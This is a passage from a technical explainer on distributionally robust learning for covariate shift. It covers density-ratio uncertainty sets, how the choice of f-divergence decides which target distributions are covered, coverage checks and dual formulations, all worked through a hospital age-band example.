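# Distributionally robust learning for covariate shift: density-ratio uncertainty sets and the choice of divergence

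## Covariate shift, density ratios and worst-case risk

Distributionally robust learning methods train predictive models for use on data distributed differently from the training data. Ordinary training minimises a model's average error on a training sample. Robust training starts from a set of distributions that the data in use might follow, and minimises the model's average error under whichever distribution makes that error largest. The methods have roots in operations research, statistics and machine learning, and are most useful where nobody can collect a sample beforehand from the setting in which the model will be used.

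Covariate shift is a common type of change in data, in which the distribution of inputs (covariates) differs between training and use but the relation between an input and its label stays the same. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) give the example of medical datasets from hospitals that serve different populations. The same symptoms point to the same diseases at every hospital.

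### Source, target and risk

The training data come from a source distribution P over inputs x and labels y, and the model will be used on data from a target distribution Q. P has density p(x)p(y|x) and Q has density q(x)q(y|x), where the first factor is the density of inputs and the second is the density of labels given an input. Under covariate shift, p(x) and q(x) differ but p(y|x) = q(y|x).

That equality is an assumption that can fail. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, consider it appropriate when human annotators produce the label by looking at x. They doubt it in tasks like predicting reoffending, where income or location may affect the label without appearing among the inputs.

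A loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on one example. The risk is its expected value, E_P[ℓ] under the source and E_Q[ℓ] under the target. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the θ with the smallest average loss on the n training examples. For a fixed θ, this average is an unbiased estimate of the source risk, but under covariate shift it is generally a biased estimate of the target risk, and collecting more source data does not remove the bias.

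For example, suppose a hospital sorts its patients into four age bands, A to D from youngest to oldest, and has trained a diagnostic model. The model does well on young patients, who are numerous, and badly on old ones. A second hospital wants to use the model on an older population.

| Cell | Source mass | Mean loss | Target mass (second hospital) | Target mass ÷ source mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
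| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The source risk is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.30. The loss in each row is an average over the patients in that age band. Under covariate shift, the same loss column applies to both hospitals because the labels within each age band have the same distribution at both. Since age is the model's only input, its errors within each band also have the same distribution.

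### The density ratio and importance weighting

The last column of the table is the density ratio, L = dQ/dP, which is how many times more likely an input is under the target than under the source. Under covariate shift, the density of the label given the input is the same for both distributions, so it cancels and leaves L(x) = q(x)/p(x), a function of the input alone. The ratio exists if the target puts no mass where the source has none, a condition called absolute continuity. Its average under the source is always one, because weighting p by q/p gives q, which sums to one.

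The target risk is then a weighted source risk. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, derive the identity in a few lines:

E_P[L(x) ℓ(θ; x, y)]

= ∫∫ (q(x)/p(x)) ℓ(θ; x, y) p(x) p(y|x) dx dy

= ∫∫ ℓ(θ; x, y) q(x) p(y|x) dx dy

= E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)].

Cancelling p(x) in the second line gives the third. The last step uses covariate shift, because q(x)p(y|x) is the target density only if p(y|x) = q(y|x). If the distribution of labels given an input had also changed, the identity would still hold with the ratio of the joint densities, q(x, y)/p(x, y), as the weight, but not with a weight that depends only on the inputs.

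For the second hospital the identity gives

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1.0 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.0 × 1.0 = 0.43.

Weighting the losses directly by the target masses also gives 0.43. The reweighted sum uses only the ratios and the losses measured at the first hospital, so it requires no diagnoses from the second.

Importance weighting applies this to training by minimising the average of L(x)ℓ(θ; x, y) over the source sample instead of the plain average loss. The usual reference is Shimodaira's 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, which showed that when a parametric model is misspecified, the best weight in large samples is the ratio of the covariate's density in the population to its density in the observations.

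Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) explain in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* that ERM still converges to the right parameters under covariate shift if the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation exactly. That setting is right at every input, so it hardly matters where the inputs fall. A misspecified model has to be wrong somewhere, and ERM puts the errors where source inputs are rare, which may be where target inputs are common.

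Their regression experiment, which fits a straight line to the curve sinc(x), shows how large the effect can be. The 150 noisy training points have inputs clustered around 1 (standard deviation 0.5), while the test inputs cluster around 2 (standard deviation 0.25). The authors weighted each training point by L raised to a power λ between 0 (ERM) and 1 (full importance weighting), and compared ways of choosing λ over 1,000 repetitions. Choosing λ by ordinary cross-validation, which scores each candidate on held-out source data, gave a mean test error of 0.356. Weighting the held-out losses by L as well reduced the error to 0.077, close to the 0.069 of the best λ in hindsight. The shift can therefore distort the choice of method as badly as the fit itself, because the held-out data also come from the source distribution.

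Full weighting converges to the right answer, but it can be unstable on small samples because a few points with very large ratios may dominate the average. Kimura and Hino describe two common remedies. One raises the density ratio to the power λ, as Sugiyama and colleagues did. The other replaces the source density in the denominator with a mixture of source and target densities, (1 − λ)p(x) + λq(x), which keeps every weight below 1/λ. Both improve stability but correct less fully for the shift.

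A more basic limitation is that L must be known, which in practice means estimating it from unlabelled inputs drawn from both distributions. Sugiyama and colleagues repeated their simulation with densities estimated partly from 100 unlabelled test inputs, and the results changed little. Without inputs from the target distribution, L cannot be estimated this way.

### An unknown target: the learner and the adversary

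Often there are no data from the target population. A company may build a diagnostic model for hospitals it has not yet signed up, or the population may drift after deployment in a direction nobody foresaw. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that this is the usual situation, so methods that rely on a target fixed in advance are restrictive.

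Their alternative keeps the weighted average and drops the claim to know the weights. The learner protects itself against every density ratio in some set U:

min over θ of max over L in U of E_P[L ℓ(θ; x, y)].

The inner maximum is the worst-case risk. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe the problem as a game between a learner and an adversary. The adversary reweights the losses to maximize their average, and the learner chooses the parameters that minimize this maximum. On a finite sample, the adversary chooses n non-negative weights, one per training example, that average to one. Duchi and Namkoong interpret this construction as importance weighting without a known target distribution.

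Three conditions define the uncertainty set U. The ratio L must be nonnegative and its source average must be one, which together make Q a probability distribution. The third condition limits how far Q may lie from P by capping some measure of their difference at a radius ρ. Without this cap, the adversary in the hospital example would put all the mass on band D, and the worst-case risk would be 1.0 regardless of the other bands. If ρ is zero and the measure is zero only when Q and P coincide, L equals one everywhere and the worst-case risk equals the source risk of 0.30. Useful radii lie between these extremes. The second hospital, with a risk of 0.43, is one point in such a set, and any set that contains it has a worst-case risk of at least 0.43.

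If the real target belongs to the uncertainty set, the target risk by definition cannot exceed the worst-case risk, and minimising the worst-case risk gives the smallest bound of this kind. This is only an upper bound, and Duchi and Namkoong point out that nothing ensures that the robust model beats ERM on a target other than the worst one. For example, the ERM model might well do better at a hospital whose patients are younger than the first hospital's.

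Duchi and Namkoong let L depend on both the input and the label, so their adversary can pick out the patients within a band whom the model misdiagnosed. This allows joint shifts, a wider class than covariate shifts, and protection against them is more conservative. For covariate shift, U should contain only ratios that depend only on x. The four-cell example meets this restriction because its adversary can choose among bands but not among patients within a band.

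### Where the approach came from

The idea of planning for the worst distribution predates its use in machine learning. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 1973 Soyster proposed robust optimisation, which uses no probabilities and seeks the decision that does best under the worst parameter value in a given set. Distributionally robust optimisation combines the two approaches, so the unknown is a distribution and the decision-maker plans for the worst one in a set.

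Early work defined the uncertainty set by moments, such as a known mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues note that very different distributions can share the same moments, so such a set always includes some implausible ones. A neighbourhood of adjustable size around a reference distribution avoids this. *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, discussion paper 2011, published in *Management Science* in 2013) builds such neighbourhoods from f-divergences and shows that the resulting problem can be solved efficiently for most of the usual choices of divergence.

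In *Robust Supervised Learning*, Bagnell (2005) studied a problem in which the test distribution may differ from the training distribution by a bounded amount. With robotics and medical diagnosis in mind, Bagnell derived an algorithm that wraps around existing learning methods to make them more robust to changes in the input distribution. Hu and colleagues trace the f-divergence version of robust supervised learning to Bagnell and to Ben-Tal and colleagues.

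Ben-Tal and colleagues allow for error in probabilities estimated from N observations, so their radius shrinks in proportion to 1/N. To protect against distribution shift, Duchi and Namkoong instead hold the radius fixed as the sample grows, because more records from the first hospital improve the estimate of its own age mix without bringing that mix closer to the second hospital's.

### Measuring the distance with an f-divergence

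An f-divergence turns the density ratio into a single number. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and average it over the source:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(L)].

If Q = P, then L is one everywhere and the divergence is zero. The divergence is never negative because f is convex, so the average of f(L) is at least f of the average of L, which is f(1) = 0. The modelling choice is which f to use, since different functions penalise departures of L from one differently.

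| Divergence | f(t) | Value for the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | t log t − t + 1 | 0.122 |
| Chi-square | ½(t − 1)² | 0.125 |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of t − 1 | 0.200 |
| Cressie–Read with power k | (tᵏ − kt + k − 1) / (k(k − 1)) | 0.125 at k = 2, 0.161 at k = 4 |

Total variation is the easiest to interpret because it is the share of mass that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here, 0.2 of the mass moves from band A to bands C and D. The Cressie–Read family contains the first two rows of the table, since k = 2 gives chi-square exactly and KL is the limit as k approaches 1. Many authors write KL with f(t) = t log t. The extra −t + 1 used here has mean zero because L has mean one, so the two forms agree.

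The meaning of a radius depends on the constants in the divergence's definition, which vary between papers. Duchi and Namkoong include a factor of ½ in chi-square. Ben-Tal and colleagues omit it from both chi-square and total variation, so a chi-square radius of 0.125 in the first convention is 0.25 in the second. They also call (t − 1)² the "modified" chi-square distance and use "chi-square distance" for (t − 1)²/t, which is a different divergence.

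For powers above 1 the Cressie–Read constraint has a simpler form. Averaging f over the source and using E_P[L] = 1 cancels the linear terms, and the condition D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ becomes

E_P[Lᵏ] ≤ 1 + k(k − 1)ρ,

as *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) states it. The divergence caps the k-th moment of the density ratio. For chi-square the cap is 1 + 2ρ on the average of L², which is the same as a cap of 2ρ on the variance of L. The second hospital has an average L² of 1.25, so it enters the chi-square set once ρ reaches 0.125.

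Higher powers give more weight to the largest ratios. Suppose the radius grows with k so that the k-th root of the right-hand side stays at 1/α, with α between 0 and 1. As k goes to infinity, only the largest ratio matters, and the constraint becomes L ≤ 1/α at every input, except possibly on a set of source probability zero.

Duchi and Namkoong interpret this bounded-ratio set as exactly the distributions of subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the source. The second hospital's largest ratio is 2, so the set includes it when α is at most ½. One can split the first hospital's patients into two equal halves, one with the second hospital's age mix and the other with masses 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The worst-case risk over the bounded-ratio set is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR) and equals the average loss on the share α of the source with the highest losses.

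Whether the set contains a given target can depend entirely on the divergence. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the source is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the target has density −log x. The density ratio L is therefore also −log x, which grows without limit as x approaches 0, so the target violates every bound L ≤ 1/α, however small α is. But the average square of the ratio under the source is only 2, so the target's chi-square divergence from the source is 0.5.

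## Checking that the source data cover the target

Importance weighting fails for any input that the source never produces, because it has no measured loss to reweight. Suppose a third hospital treats patients over 90, and the first hospital treats none. Patients over 90 form a fifth band, E.

| Cell | Source mass | Mean loss | Target mass (third hospital) | Target mass ÷ source mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
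| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| E | 0 | unknown | 0.1 | undefined |

Weighting the source losses by the four ratios that exist gives 0.33. The third hospital's risk is 0.33 + 0.1m, where m is the model's mean loss on patients in band E (over 90). More records from the first hospital will not help estimate m. Rescaling the four weights so that they average one gives 0.33 ÷ 0.9 = 0.37. This assumes the model does as well on patients over 90 as on the third hospital's other patients, which looks optimistic because the loss rises with age across the other four bands.

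### Absolute continuity

The third hospital violates absolute continuity, which requires every event with source probability zero to have target probability zero. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) notes that similar assumptions are called positivity in causal inference and support overlap in importance sampling. Absolute continuity can fail even when the target stays within the source's range. If the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target puts a tenth of its mass on exactly 0.5, the source gives that point probability zero, so L does not exist.

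Without absolute continuity, the covariate shift assumption no longer determines how labels depend on inputs throughout the target. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that a distribution determines the conditional distribution of labels only up to events of probability zero. Any distribution of diagnoses in band E is therefore consistent with the first hospital's data, even if we assume that labels given inputs have the same distribution at both hospitals. As a result, the average of any such conditional probability over the third hospital's patients is arbitrary.

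### The limiting slope of f

Whether an uncertainty set admits the third hospital depends on how its divergence treats a cell with source mass zero. The formula asks for 0 × f(0.1/0), which has no value as it stands. To give it one, let the source mass of band E be a small number ε and write t = 0.1/ε. The cell then contributes

ε f(0.1/ε) = 0.1 × f(t)/t,

and t goes to infinity as ε goes to zero. Jin, Laeven and den Hertog (2025), in *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities*, state the resulting convention: an unseen cell contributes its target mass times the limit of f(t)/t. This limit is the slope that f approaches for very large ratios. If it is infinite, any target mass on an unseen cell makes the divergence infinite, and no finite radius admits the target.

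| Divergence | f(t) | Limiting slope | Value for the third hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t log t − t + 1 | infinite | infinite |
| Chi-square | ½(t − 1)² | infinite | infinite |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of t − 1 | ½ | 0.200 |
| Reverse KL | −log t + t − 1 | 1 | 0.196 |
| Neyman chi-square | (t − 1)²/t | 1 | 0.333 |

The slope is also infinite for every Cressie–Read divergence with power above 1, and for the bounded-ratio set behind CVaR, whose f jumps to infinity once t exceeds 1/α. For powers k between 0 and 1, Kuhn and colleagues give the slope as 1/(1 − k). The last row is the "chi-square distance" of Ben-Tal and colleagues. Unlike the chi-square used here, it admits the third hospital.

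Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, use "popping" for giving mass to a cell that has none in the source, and "suppressing" for removing all mass from a cell that has some. KL and chi-square allow suppressing but not popping, and total variation allows both. Reverse KL, which swaps the roles of source and target, allows popping but not suppressing, so a reverse-KL set of any radius excludes a geriatric hospital with no patients in band A.

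A divergence with a finite slope still limits how much mass can move to unseen inputs. Under total variation, the limit is the radius ρ. Under reverse KL, multiplying the mass of every source cell by 1 − s frees a share s with the smallest possible divergence, −log(1 − s), so the limit is 1 − exp(−ρ). At a radius of 0.2, an adversary could move 20% of the patients to band E under total variation and 18% under reverse KL.

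Love and Bayraksan tried this on a small planning problem for two electricity generators with six scenarios. Their data contained five of the scenarios once each and the most expensive not at all. With a reverse-KL set sized as a 95% confidence region, the worst-case distribution gave the unobserved scenario a probability of 0.63. The calculation is possible because an engineering model supplies the cost of a scenario that has never occurred. In supervised learning the loss depends on a label, and nobody has labels for band E. When all the scenarios come from observation, Love and Bayraksan recommend divergences that cannot give probability to an unobserved one. They see a use for the other divergences when experts have added scenarios to the list.

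Most work on total variation avoids the problem through how it defines the uncertainty set. Kuhn and colleagues distinguish the standard set, which contains every distribution within the radius, from a restricted set that also requires absolute continuity. The two sets are the same for KL and chi-square but differ for total variation and reverse KL, where only the restricted set excludes the third hospital.

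### The adversary on a finite sample

With a finite sample, the reference distribution puts mass 1/n on each training example. Absolute continuity with respect to this empirical distribution is much stronger than absolute continuity with respect to P, because it rules out any probability mass outside the sample.

A sample can miss a group that the source does produce. If one patient in a thousand is over 90, a sample of 500 contains no such patient with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. The density ratio still exists in the population, but the adversary has no example from that group to upweight. It likewise has no typewritten examples to upweight when a classifier trained only on handwritten digits is used on typewritten ones.

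Divergences computed on the training sample are always finite, even when the source does not cover the target at all, so they cannot be used to detect missing coverage. The most extreme reweighting puts all the mass on one example, where L is n. Its KL divergence is log n and its chi-square divergence is (n − 1)/2.

A standard total variation set has the opposite problem, because its adversary may move a share ρ of the probability mass to any possible input and label. The worst-case risk therefore depends on the largest loss over all possible inputs and labels, and is infinite if the loss is unbounded. Restricting the adversary to the training points keeps the worst-case risk finite but ignores everything outside the sample.

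### Overlap is not enough

Two distributions can have positive density everywhere and still be too far apart for a given divergence. Let the source P be the standard normal distribution N(0, 1), and let the target be N(μ, 1), the same bell curve with its centre moved to μ. Dividing the densities gives

L(x) = exp(μx − μ²/2).

The KL divergence is the target average of log L, which is μ × μ − μ²/2 = μ²/2. The source average of L² is exp(μ²), so the chi-square divergence is (exp(μ²) − 1)/2. Both divergences are finite for every μ, but L grows without limit as x moves in the direction of the shift. No bound L ≤ 1/α therefore holds, and no CVaR set contains the target, even for a tiny shift.

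A change in spread is more delicate. For a target N(0, σ²) the ratio is

L(x) = (1/σ) exp((x²/2)(1 − 1/σ²)).

If σ is below 1, L never exceeds 1/σ, so the target belongs to the CVaR set with α = σ. If σ is above 1, L grows in both tails. Multiplying Lᵏ by the source density gives a constant times exp(−(x²/2)(1 − k(1 − 1/σ²))), which has a finite integral only if k(1 − 1/σ²) is below 1. The Cressie–Read divergence with power k above 1 is therefore finite only if σ² is below k/(k − 1). This threshold is 2 for chi-square (k = 2) and 4/3 for k = 4, and it falls towards 1 as k grows, whereas KL is finite for every σ.

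| Target | KL | Chi-square | Cressie–Read, k = 4 | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0.5, 1) | 0.125 | 0.142 | 0.290 | unbounded |
| N(1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.859 | 33.5 | unbounded |
| N(0, 0.5) | 0.097 | 0.077 | 0.066 | 1.41 |
| N(0, 1.5) | 0.047 | 0.077 | infinite | unbounded |
| N(0, 2) | 0.153 | infinite | infinite | unbounded |

N(0.5, 1) and N(0, 2) are about equally far from the source in KL divergence, but no chi-square set contains N(0, 2). The two targets with chi-square 0.077 also differ at k = 4. A source broader than the target is far safer than a narrower one, which is a reason to collect training data from as varied a population as possible.

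When a target falls outside the uncertainty set only because of a thin tail, its risk can exceed the worst-case risk over the set only slightly, provided the loss is bounded. For example, the CVaR set with α = 0.1 requires L ≤ 10, but for the target N(1, 1) the ratio exceeds 10 at inputs above 2.8, where 3.6% of the target mass lies. Capping L at 10 removes about 0.010 of the total weight. For a loss between 0 and 1, the target risk can therefore exceed the CVaR by at most 0.010, even though the target is outside the set for every α. This bound does not hold for an unbounded loss, which may be very large in the tail.

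Tails also matter for methods that estimate the ratio. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) identifies the ratio's tails as crucial for controlling error under covariate shift, and gives the example of a Gamma(1, 1) source and a Gamma(2, 1) target, for which L(x) = x. Substituting u = exp(−x) turns this pair into the uniform source and −log u target of Liu and colleagues, so its chi-square divergence is again 0.5. In the 2025 paper's simulations, unweighted training on the source could beat methods that correct the loss, even when those methods used the true density ratio.

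*Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) calls the bounded-ratio condition "stringent". The paper's condition for transferring results from source to target also holds for unbounded ratios with light tails, and for heavy-tailed ratios if one truncates the weights at a suitable level.

### Mean shifts in many dimensions

Suppose there are d inputs, with P = N(0, I) and Q = N(μ, I), where μ is now a vector and I is the identity matrix. The formulas stay the same except that the squared length of μ replaces μ². If every coordinate shifts by 0.5, the squared length is 0.25d, so KL grows in proportion to d, while the average of L² grows exponentially in d because it is a product over coordinates.

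| Inputs, each shifted by 0.5 | KL | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.142 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 5.59 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ |

A fixed radius therefore protects against smaller shifts in each input as the number of inputs grows. A chi-square radius of 1 covers mean shifts whose squared length is at most log 3, or about 1.10. If the shift is equal across 100 inputs, that allows 0.10 standard deviations in each, compared with 0.14 for a KL radius of 1.

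Having many inputs does not by itself increase the divergences. If only one of the 100 inputs shifts by 0.5, the divergences are the same as in the first row. Removing inputs that shift but are irrelevant to the label can therefore reduce the divergences enough for the source data to cover the target, provided that the distribution of the label given the remaining inputs is still the same in the source and the target.

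### Checks with unlabelled target inputs

Unlabelled inputs from the target make it possible to look for gaps in coverage before training. One check trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With n inputs from the source and m from the target, let c(x) be the probability that an input at x comes from the target. Bayes' rule gives

L(x) = (n/m) × c(x)/(1 − c(x)),

so a value of c(x) close to 1 marks a region that the source barely covers.

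The classifier's overall accuracy can fail to reveal such a region. With equal numbers from both hospitals, the best possible accuracy is (1 + total variation)/2. The second and third hospitals each have a total variation of 0.2 from the first, so the best classifier is right 60% of the time for both. Only the individual values of c(x) distinguish them. The highest value is 0.67 at the second hospital, in band D, and 1 at the third, in band E.

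A classifier can separate source from target inputs with high accuracy even when absolute continuity holds. For the 100-input mean shift above, the best classifier is right 99.4% of the time, although both densities are positive everywhere. The density ratio therefore exists, but a realistic sample contains almost no source inputs that look like target inputs.

Another check is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It estimates how many unweighted examples the weighted sample is equivalent to. If the ratios have a finite second moment, the effective sample size divided by n approaches 1/E_P[L²] as n grows, which is 1/(1 + 2ρ) for a target at chi-square divergence ρ. With 1,000 examples, the effective sample size is 800 at the second hospital, 368 for the normal target N(1, 1), and only 18 for N(2, 1).

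Effective sample size can miss parts of the target that the source doesn't cover, because it is calculated only from the weights of source examples. The third hospital's four defined ratios give 0.9² ÷ 0.95 = 0.85, a better score than the second hospital's 0.80, even though the first hospital covers all of the second's patients and only 90% of the third's. The average weight reveals the gap because it is 0.9 instead of 1, but not if the estimation method forces the weights to average one, as many implementations do. A heavy-tailed ratio is also hard to detect, because every sample gives a finite average of L² even when the true average is infinite, as it is for the target N(0, 2).

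A global effective sample size may also measure the wrong region. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study question-answering systems that may decline to answer but must answer a minimum share of the target's questions with a limited error rate. In one family of synthetic problems, the number of labelled examples needed correlated strongly with the second moment of the weights among the questions answered (rank correlation 0.94), but hardly with global effective sample size (0.03).

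Their theory also shows that if all one knows about the weights is an upper limit, no method can certify the required error rate and answer rate across all shifts within that limit, however many labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples are available. Certification becomes possible again if the weights are assumed to be constant within cells fixed in advance. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) similarly concludes that no efficient method can estimate the average of a function over the target in full generality, so one must assume some regularity of either the function or the two densities. In a classifier check, the choice of classifier introduces assumptions of this kind, and an inflexible classifier can miss a gap in coverage.

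### Uncertainty sets that reach new inputs

If the checks reveal target inputs that the source does not cover, the best remedy is labelled data from that region. If such data are unavailable, several kinds of uncertainty set extend beyond the source, but each relies on an assumption in place of the missing observations.

Wasserstein sets are defined by how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Kuhn and colleagues compare the distributions to two piles of sand. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total distance the sand must travel to reshape one pile into the other, weighted by the amount moved. Other versions use other powers of the distance. If neighbouring age bands are one unit apart, the second hospital is at distance 0.5 from the first and the third is at distance 0.6. Band E thus adds only 0.1 to the Wasserstein distance, whereas it raises chi-square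 from 0.125 to infinity.

The worst case over such a set has a form that a learner can use. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, give it for a general moving cost c and budget r:

max over Q of E_Q[ℓ] = min over λ > 0 of { λr + E_P[ max over z′ of (ℓ(z′) − λc(z, z′)) ] }.

Each training example z moves to the point z′ where its loss minus a penalty for the move is highest, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the training methods that Birrell and Shen analyse, the penalty for changing a label is infinite, so a moved example keeps its label. For example, if a patient aged 89 is moved to age 91, the diagnosis stays the same. This is plausible for short moves but less so for long ones. If the true relation between age and diagnosis changes between the original age and the new one,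 the resulting distribution is no longer a covariate shift.

These sets rely on the loss varying smoothly with the input. If the mean loss rises by at most 0.5 from one band to the next, including the step from D to E, then a target at distance 0.6 has a risk of at most 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.60. Chen and Xia build a similar bound without requiring covariate shift. They pair source inputs with nearby target inputs and add a term for the average difference between the paired inputs' label distributions. Estimating that term requires labelled target data.

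Wasserstein sets depend heavily on the choice of distance, and that choice is much less natural for images or text than for age. Training against these sets also takes a lot of computation, because the inner search over z′ is hard for a neural network, whose loss has many local maxima. *3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, 2026) notes that exact reformulations typically assume a convex objective, and that the usual approximations can be overly conservative.

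In *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Chen and Wang (2024) reduce the conservatism of decisions about a single new input x by intersecting two Wasserstein balls of outcome distributions. One ball is centered on an estimate from training examples near x, which becomes unreliable where such examples are scarce. The other is centered on the estimate of a parametric model such as linear regression, which extrapolates better but may have the wrong form. The exact version has many decision variables, so they also offer a substitute that needs less computation.

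Birrell and Shen combine reweighting and transport in a divergence that first reweights the source, penalized by an f-divergence, and then moves the result, penalized by a transport cost. To reach the third hospital, one can reweight the first hospital's patients to the second hospital's age mix, with a chi-square divergence of 0.125, and then move a tenth of all patients from band D to band E, with a transport cost of 0.1. The total is 0.225, compared with 0.6 for transport alone, but this comparison is meaningful only if one accepts counting a unit of divergence the same as a unit of transport cost. Their guarantees for the combined uncertainty set apply to classification and assume that the loss changes smoothly with the input.

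Sinkhorn sets add an entropy penalty to the transport cost, which spreads the mass of each moved point over many destinations. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, say these sets allow continuous worst-case distributions while keeping the problem tractable. The user must also choose the strength of the penalty. The distance is also difficult to measure. Chen and Xia report that the standard estimate of entropic transport tends to be too large in high dimensions, and propose a correction.

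Kernel-distance sets use the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest gap between the source and target averages of any function with norm at most one in a class defined by a kernel. If the kernel is bounded, this distance is finite even when the target extends beyond the source's range. If the loss has norm at most B in that class, the target risk exceeds the source risk by at most B times the distance. This bound does not require a density ratio, but it is useless if the loss has a huge norm or lies outside the class, as may happen with a neural network.

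Generative sets use a trained generator to produce the new inputs. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into samples resembling its training data. The adversary adjusts the generator's parameters to raise the learner's loss, subject to a limit on how badly the generator fits the source data. The adjusted generator then produces a dataset, the learner trains on it, and the cycle repeats.

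The limit on the fit also bounds the reverse KL divergence, up to an additive error, and this bound allows the generator to produce inputs that the source does not. A reverse KL of 0.2 lets the generator place up to 18% of its mass anywhere, so whether its inputs in new regions are realistic depends on how well it extrapolates. In *3D-Learning* the generator produces labels along with inputs, and the constraint does not keep those labels correct where the source has no data.

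The 2025 paper tested the method on renewable energy forecasting, with test data from various regions and years. The method's mean squared error averaged 0.016 across the test sets, against 0.029 for KL training, 0.034 for Wasserstein training and 0.045 for ordinary training. On the hardest test set, the errors were 0.051, 0.083, 0.088 and 0.095, in the same order. These are large gains on real shifts, but in only one application. The method also requires running and repeatedly updating a diffusion model inside the training loop, and it is proved to converge only to an approximately stationary point, which may not be the best robust model.

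## Choosing the divergence

Two uncertainty sets can both contain the target distribution and still give very different bounds on its risk, because the divergence determines how far the adversary can upweight each loss. Comparing divergences therefore requires solving the adversary's problem. When the input is continuous, the adversary searches over infinitely many density ratios, but convex duality reduces the problem to a minimisation over two numbers. The solution also gives the adversary's weight on each loss.

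### The dual of the worst-case risk

Fix a model and write ℓ for its loss. The adversary's problem is to

maximise E_P[Lℓ] over L ≥ 0, subject to E_P[f(L)] ≤ ρ and E_P[L] = 1.

The Lagrangian has a multiplier λ ≥ 0 for the divergence constraint and a multiplier η, which may have either sign, for the total-mass constraint.

E_P[Lℓ] + λ(ρ − E_P[f(L)]) + η(1 − E_P[L])

= λρ + η + E_P[L(ℓ − η) − λf(L)].

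If L satisfies both constraints, the λ term on the first line is at least zero and the η term is zero, so the Lagrangian is at least E_P[Lℓ]. Maximising it over every L ≥ 0, including those that break the constraints, therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk for any λ and η.

This maximisation is easy because nothing ties one example to another any more. At an example with loss ℓ, the adversary picks the number t that achieves

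max over t ≥ 0 of {t(ℓ − η) − λf(t)} = λf*((ℓ − η)/λ),

where f*(s), the convex conjugate of f, is the maximum of st − f(t) over t ≥ 0. The lowest of the upper bounds is

min over λ ≥ 0 and η of { λρ + η + E_P[λf*((ℓ − η)/λ)] }.

Kuhn and colleagues prove that this minimum equals the worst-case risk over the targets that the source covers, provided that ρ is positive, f is continuous at 1 and the source risk is not minus infinity. If the set also admits targets that the source does not cover, the minimisation has the added constraint that η plus λ times the limiting slope of f must be at least the largest loss at any possible input and label. For KL and chi-square the slope is infinite, so the constraint has no effect.

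Both numbers have a meaning. λ is the rate at which the worst-case risk rises with the radius, and η is a baseline that the adversary subtracts from every loss. Birrell (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Variance Minimization*, treats a more general problem that adds a variance penalty to the expected loss, and obtains the adversary's weights by differentiating the dual. Without the penalty they are

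L = (f*)′((ℓ − η)/λ).

Since f* is convex, its derivative never decreases, so a higher loss never gets a smaller weight. The divergence determines only how steeply the weights rise with the loss.

### The Cressie–Read form

For a Cressie–Read divergence with power k above 1, one of the two numbers drops out. The derivative of st − f(t) is zero when (t^(k−1) − 1)/(k − 1) = s, which gives

t = (1 + (k − 1)s)^(1/(k−1)),

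or t = 0 if the bracket is negative. Write k* = k/(k − 1), and let a subscript plus mean that negative values become zero. Substituting t back gives

f*(s) = [ (1 + (k − 1)s)₊^(k*) − 1 ] / k.

Now put this into the dual and rename η − λ/(k − 1) as η, which changes nothing because η ranges over all numbers. The quantity to minimise becomes

η + λ(1 + k(k − 1)ρ)/(k(k − 1)) + λ^(1−k*) × ((k − 1)^(k*)/k) × E_P[(ℓ − η)₊^(k*)].

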